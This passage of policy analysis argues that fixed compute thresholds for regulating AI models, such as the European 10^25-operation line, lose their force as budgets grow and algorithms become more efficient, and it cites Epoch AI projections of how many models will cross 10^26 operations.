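The number of models above a fixed threshold will grow even without such rapid progress, because budgets are rising too. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. At the present pace, a regulator would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep supervising only the largest runs. It could raise the threshold in line with constant-cost growth if it wanted to exempt developers with small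 budgets instead.

Raising the threshold creates another problem, because better algorithms let developers build more capable models below it. The Abilene run uses 400 times as many operations as the European threshold of 10^25. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match that run's abilities while staying below 10^25 operations after about five and a half years, however slowly hardware improved. Raising the threshold to exempt small developers who had crossed it because of cheaper hardware would then also exempt some models as capable as today's best.
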